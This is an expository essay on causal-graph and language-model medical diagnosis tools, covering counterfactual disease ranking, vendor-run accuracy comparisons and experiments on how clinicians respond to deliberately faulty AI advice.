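In an invented example, 1,000 of 2,000 long-term smokers have emphysema and 100 have angina, and neither disease makes the other more likely. Angina causes chest pain in 80 of the 100 smokers who have it. Causes outside the network produce chest pain in 5% of all the smokers, and emphysema produces it in none. In all, 176 smokers have chest pain.

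| Disease | Have the disease, out of 176 with chest pain | Would lose the pain if cured of it |
|---|---|---|
| Emphysema | 88 (50%) | 0 |
| Angina | 81 (46%) | 76 (43%) |

Emphysema is the most probable disease, but angina ranks first by expected disablement, with a score of 0.43 against zero for emphysema. A disease's score rises with each symptom it explains, so the measure favours a disease that accounts for all the symptoms over one that accounts for only some.

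Richens and colleagues also define expected sufficiency, the number of symptoms the disease would still produce if every other cause were absent. For angina that is 80 out of 176, or 0.45. The two measures gave almost identical results in their tests.

Nobody can observe the same patient with and without angina at once, so records alone cannot provide these numbers. They also depend on the direction of the arrows and, in this network, on the noisy-OR rule. A reversed arrow can therefore change the diagnosis. If the arrow ran from CRP to pneumonia, curing the pneumonia in the model would leave the CRP high, so the model would not count pneumonia as a cause of it. The two pneumonia networks that gave identical probabilities would therefore give different counterfactual rankings.

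### The test against 44 doctors

Richens and colleagues used a hand-built network of risk factors, diseases and symptoms. Its disease rates came from epidemiological data and its other probabilities from doctors and medical sources. A separate group of doctors wrote 1,671 cases. Another 44 doctors each diagnosed at least 50 of them, listing as many possible diseases as they wished (2.6 on average). For each case, the algorithms returned a list as long as the doctor's. An answer counted as correct if the true disease appeared anywhere on the list.

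| Who made the list | Correct |
|---|---|
| Doctors, on average | 71.4% |
| Network, ranking by probability | 72.5% |
| Network, ranking by expected sufficiency | 77.3% |

The counterfactual ranking did at least as well as 33 of the 44 doctors. The doctors could also read case notes that the algorithms did not receive.

The new ranking made the network's first choice correct only 2.5% more often, but among lists of more than five diseases, it cut the number that missed the true disease by about 30%. It placed the true disease higher in 25% of cases and lower in 2%, and the improvement was greatest for rare diseases.

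These gains need an explanation, because if a network's probabilities are right for the test cases, no other order can list the diseases patients have better, on average, than ranking them by probability. One explanation is that "the correct disease" here meant the disease causing the symptoms. When someone writes a case by choosing a disease and then listing its symptoms, the correct disease always causes the symptoms, which favors a ranking designed to find causes. In a clinic, a doctor may also need to find a dangerous disease that is not causing the patient's complaint, and the counterfactual ranking would move it down the list.

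The mix of cases may also have favored the counterfactual ranking. About 35% of them involved diseases that were rare or rarer for the patient's age and sex, probably a far larger share than a general practice would see. A ranking by probability relies on ordinary disease rates, so an unusual mix puts it at a disadvantage. But this can't explain the whole gain, since the counterfactual ranking also did better on very common diseases.

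Both rankings used the same causal links and probabilities, so the study doesn't compare hand-built graphs with learned ones. It supports using causal links for diagnosis as well as treatment, if the links are right. A cautious hospital could show doctors both rankings and mark any disease that is probable but explains none of the symptoms.

Richens, Lee and Johri all worked for Babylon Health, which offered an online symptom checker, but their original article declared no competing interests. Their *Author Correction* (2021) disclosed their employment, corrected errors in a table and made the code and test data available. Outsiders can therefore examine the results, though the results still come from a company with an interest in them.

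### A Bayesian assistant tested by its makers

The Babylon network had no arrows between symptoms, so it could count overlapping findings twice. Swelling, redness and pain in a knee, for example, can all be signs of one inflamed joint. *A Novel Bayesian General Medical Diagnostic Assistant Achieves Superior Accuracy* (Jones and Jones, 2022) describes a program called MidasMed that tries to avoid double counting by grouping such findings under an intermediate variable and limiting their combined effect.

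MidasMed also links diseases when one can cause another. A blood clot in the leg can travel to the lung, so a patient with a swollen leg and breathlessness may have clots in both places. MidasMed can give both conditions a high probability instead of treating them as competing explanations. Such a link might have helped the QMR network with the patient whose narrowed heart valve had raised the pressure in the lungs.

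Jones and Jones tested MidasMed and five other tools on 30 short published cases, using only what a patient could report. They took the figures for Babylon's tool and for three physicians from an earlier study of that tool.

| Tool or group | Correct disease ranked first |
|---|---|
| MidasMed | 28 of 30 (93%) |
| Physicians | 75% |
| Ada | 22 of 30 (73%) |
| Babylon | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| Symptomate | 21 of 30 (70%) |
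| WebMD | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Isabel | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| Buoy | 11 of 21 (52%) |

Jones and Jones work for the company that created MidasMed, and one of them typed the cases into all the tools except Babylon's. They left out cases about diseases that MidasMed did not yet cover. MidasMed covered about 200 families of disease, so it had fewer possible wrong answers than a tool with wider coverage. They argue that adding less common diseases would probably not hurt its results on these cases, but they did not test this.

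With only 30 cases, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 78% to 99% for MidasMed and 65% to 84% for the physicians. The experiment also compared whole products, so it cannot show how much the extra links contributed. Jones and Jones credit those links for the result but leave measuring the effect of each feature to later work.

The person entering the symptoms may affect accuracy as much as the graph does. In a 2015 study of 23 symptom checkers, people without clinical training entered the cases, and the tools ranked the correct disease first 34% of the time. The tools in the 2022 comparison averaged 68%. Jones and Jones think the tools have improved, but acknowledge that a doctor may be better at matching a patient's words to the program's terms.

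### High scores without an explicit graph

Recent systems can diagnose difficult cases without an explicit causal graph. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study of MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates language models. Microsoft AI published the study in *Science* on 22 October 2026. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests.

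| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians had reference materials for the very hard cases. The result on typical emergencies is more relevant to everyday care, and the system still led by 33 percentage points there. A hospital that only wants a correct diagnosis therefore has little reason to require an explicit graph.

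These figures can't be compared directly with the earlier ones, because Babylon's doctors received a fixed description and could list several diseases, whereas Microsoft's physicians had to decide what to ask and which tests to order. The difference between the 83% and the 77% therefore does not show whether adding a graph would help or hinder a language model.

### What accuracy on written cases leaves open

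Written cases have an advantage over hospital records because the case writer knows which disease the patient has, so a disease that doctors usually miss still counts as present. With hospital records, a model could score well by repeating doctors' mistakes, as in the earlier example of pneumonia without a fever.

A set of written cases rarely shows how many false alarms a tool would cause. Suppose a tool recognises 95 out of 100 written cases of a blood clot in the lung. In a clinic, perhaps 10 of 1,000 patients with chest pain have such a clot. If the tool also suggests a clot for 10% of the other 990, doctors will investigate 99 people without a clot to find about 10 with one. That may be worthwhile, but the 95% score doesn't count the false alarms.

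Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. Two tools could each get 80 of 100 cases right, with one missing 20 colds and the other missing 20 heart attacks. A safety comparison has to weight each missed disease by the harm of missing it, and include the harm from unnecessary tests and treatment.

Giving doctors an accurate tool may not make their diagnoses more accurate. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned physicians to use a language model or only conventional resources. GPT-4 did well on its own, but access to it did not significantly improve the physicians' reasoning, as summarized in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. A later trial found a modest improvement on patient care tasks. The benefit of a more accurate system therefore depends on whether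 doctors accept its good advice and reject its bad advice.

### Doctors given deliberately wrong advice

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether 457 hospital clinicians would catch a faulty model. The clinicians, who included physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, read cases of sudden respiratory failure with symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

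Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a reasonably accurate model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the clinicians also saw explanations in the form of coloured maps showing which parts of the X-ray had most influenced the model. Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

| Predictions shown | Change without explanations | Change with explanations |
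|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased model lowered diagnostic accuracy about four times as much as the standard model raised it. If these averages held elsewhere, and more than about one patient in five received biased predictions without explanations, clinicians would diagnose more accurately with no AI (2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3) = 20%).

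Explanations recovered only 2.3 points of the loss, with a confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. A useful benefit is therefore possible, but the experiment gives no good reason to rely on one.

One of the biased models predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows an example in which the map highlights signs of age, such as bone density, instead of the lungs. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it.

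A causal graph might make such an error easier to notice, because "age" is clearer than a coloured patch on an X-ray. But old age raises the risk of pneumonia, so a reviewer would probably approve the arrow. The fault would be in the probability table, where being 80 would be given far too much weight.

*Fool Me Once?* (2024) compared text with visual explanations in a clinical decision-support setting and found that text led users to rely too much on the system. When the AI's answer was wrong, a correct explanation made users more likely to agree with that answer. Causal graphs carry the same risk, because a statement such as "CRP is high because the patient has inflammation" may be true and still make a wrong diagnosis of pneumonia more convincing.

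### Training and experience

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course on what language models can do, how to question them and how to evaluate their answers critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o.

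Half of the physicians received the original advice, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of physicians in both groups chose to consult the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

| Measure | Original advice | Errors in three cases |
|---|---|---|
| Overall diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

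Three physicians scored the reasoning without knowing which group they were marking. The score covered the list of possible diseases, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. After statistical adjustment, the groups' scores differed by 14.0 points.

The averages include the three cases with unaltered advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the faulty advice reduced the reasoning score by about 23 points in the other three.

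Participants in the trial still made serious mistakes after 20 hours of training. Because all of them had taken the course, the trial can't show whether training reduced such mistakes. No group worked without AI, so we also can't tell whether half-faulty advice was worse than none.

Medical experience seems to give some protection against a faulty model. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms after showing them suggested ratings, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

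| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to get the right answer, but they still failed more than half the time. According to the review, these figures should not be applied directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated.

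*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found 13 studies that separated the effects of correct and incorrect advice. Incorrect advice often reduced performance, but people agreed with it less often than with correct advice, and experts were less likely to follow it. Clinicians therefore catch some errors, but not reliably enough to be the only protection.

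In Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the researcher Xu says that experienced doctors can check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced users may treat the explanation itself as part of the evidence. The clinicians who most need help from a diagnostic graph may therefore be the least able to notice that it is wrong.

### Labels that patients' outcomes contradict

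*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments testing whether doctors correct a bad model after seeing what happens to their patients. A total of 223 physicians treated a series of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. False labels, supposedly produced by an AI, described half the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as less sensitive.

For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated how well the drug worked for each group, from 0 (completely ineffective) to 100 (completely effective).

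| Experiment and label | Share given the drug | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug, "highly sensitive" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Effective drug, "less sensitive" | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug, "highly sensitive" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug, "less sensitive" | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The labels led physicians to withhold an effective drug from many patients with the wrong label, and to think a useless drug worked fairly well.

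The physicians' own treatment decisions made it harder for them to see whether the drug worked. In the second experiment, a typical physician gave the drug to about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and saw about 16 recover. That looks like success unless the physician compares it with the untreated patients in that group. There were only about seven of them, and about five would also have recovered.

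The false label could appear correct in hospital records. In the first experiment, the treatment rates imply that about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients recovered, compared with 48% of the others, because more of them received an effective drug. An auditor who compared recovery by label alone would think the AI had been right. Comparing recovery separately among treated and untreated patients would remove the difference.

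Vinas and colleagues warn that the task was artificial. The physicians had no medical history, and nobody told them whether the AI had been validated, so they may reasonably have assumed it had. The experiments also concerned treatment, not diagnosis, and did not test whether labels from a colleague would have had the same effect. But the results still give reason not to assume that doctors will discover a false link just by using it.

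### Checking one diagnosis and checking a graph

In all these experiments, clinicians judged individual patients with an AI's answer in front of them. Reviewing a causal graph before anyone uses it is a different task. The reviewer can take days, read the literature and consider a general claim, such as "asthma lowers the risk of death from pneumonia", with no patient waiting. A reviewer who writes down the expected links before seeing the graph has no AI answer to agree with.

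A doctor treating a patient can catch errors that a reviewer looking only at variable names would miss. For example, the doctor may see an obvious sign that contradicts the diagnosis, or notice that the record lists a drug the patient has stopped taking.

The consequences of missing an error also differ. Suppose a faulty link causes bad advice for 200 patients a year, and each clinician has a 30% chance of noticing the problem.

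- If one clinician reviews the graph in advance, there is a 30% chance of protecting all 200 patients and a 70% chance of protecting none.
- If doctors check each diagnosis, they protect about 60 patients and miss the error in about 140. But one doctor's report could lead the hospital to correct the link for everyone else.

A second reviewer would raise the chance of catching the error in advance to 51% if the two reviewers' mistakes were independent. Two specialists with the same training would probably catch it less often.

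The poor results with wrong advice therefore do not show that reviewing a graph is useless, but there is much less evidence about graph review. Outside experts overlooked missing links in the spinal network, while clinicians' judgments of the intensive-care rules helped expose faults. Neither study measured what share of all the errors the clinicians found.

Researchers could measure whether clinicians catch a faulty model by planting known errors in its graph. They might reverse five arrows, remove five links, give five variables the wrong codes and alter five probabilities, then ask clinicians to find the errors. One group would see the finished graph immediately, and another would first write down the links they expected. Researchers would also need to count the correct arrows that clinicians rejected, since a reviewer could catch every error by objecting to everything.

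### A direct comparison of hand-built and learned graphs

None of the experiments described here assigned clinicians to use either a hand-built graph or a learned one. Richens and colleagues changed the ranking but kept the graph, Jones and Jones compared whole products, and the studies of wrong advice changed the predictions. Their results can't be combined to work out which kind of graph leads to safer care.

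A trial directly comparing expert-built and data-learned graphs would randomly assign doctors to use one or the other, with the same variables, patient information and screen design. A third group would work without a graph, in case both graphs did harm. The researchers would need independently confirmed diagnoses and would count missed serious diseases, unnecessary treatment and delays as well as correct diagnoses.

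A trial comparing doctors' diagnostic accuracy with two different causal graphs would have to be large. If doctors missed a serious disease in 5% of patients with one graph and 4% with the other, the trial would need about 6,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if each doctor treated many of them. A smaller study with simulated patients could test whether doctors notice errors in a graph. This would be a sensible first step because planting dangerous errors in a system used for real patients would be unethical.
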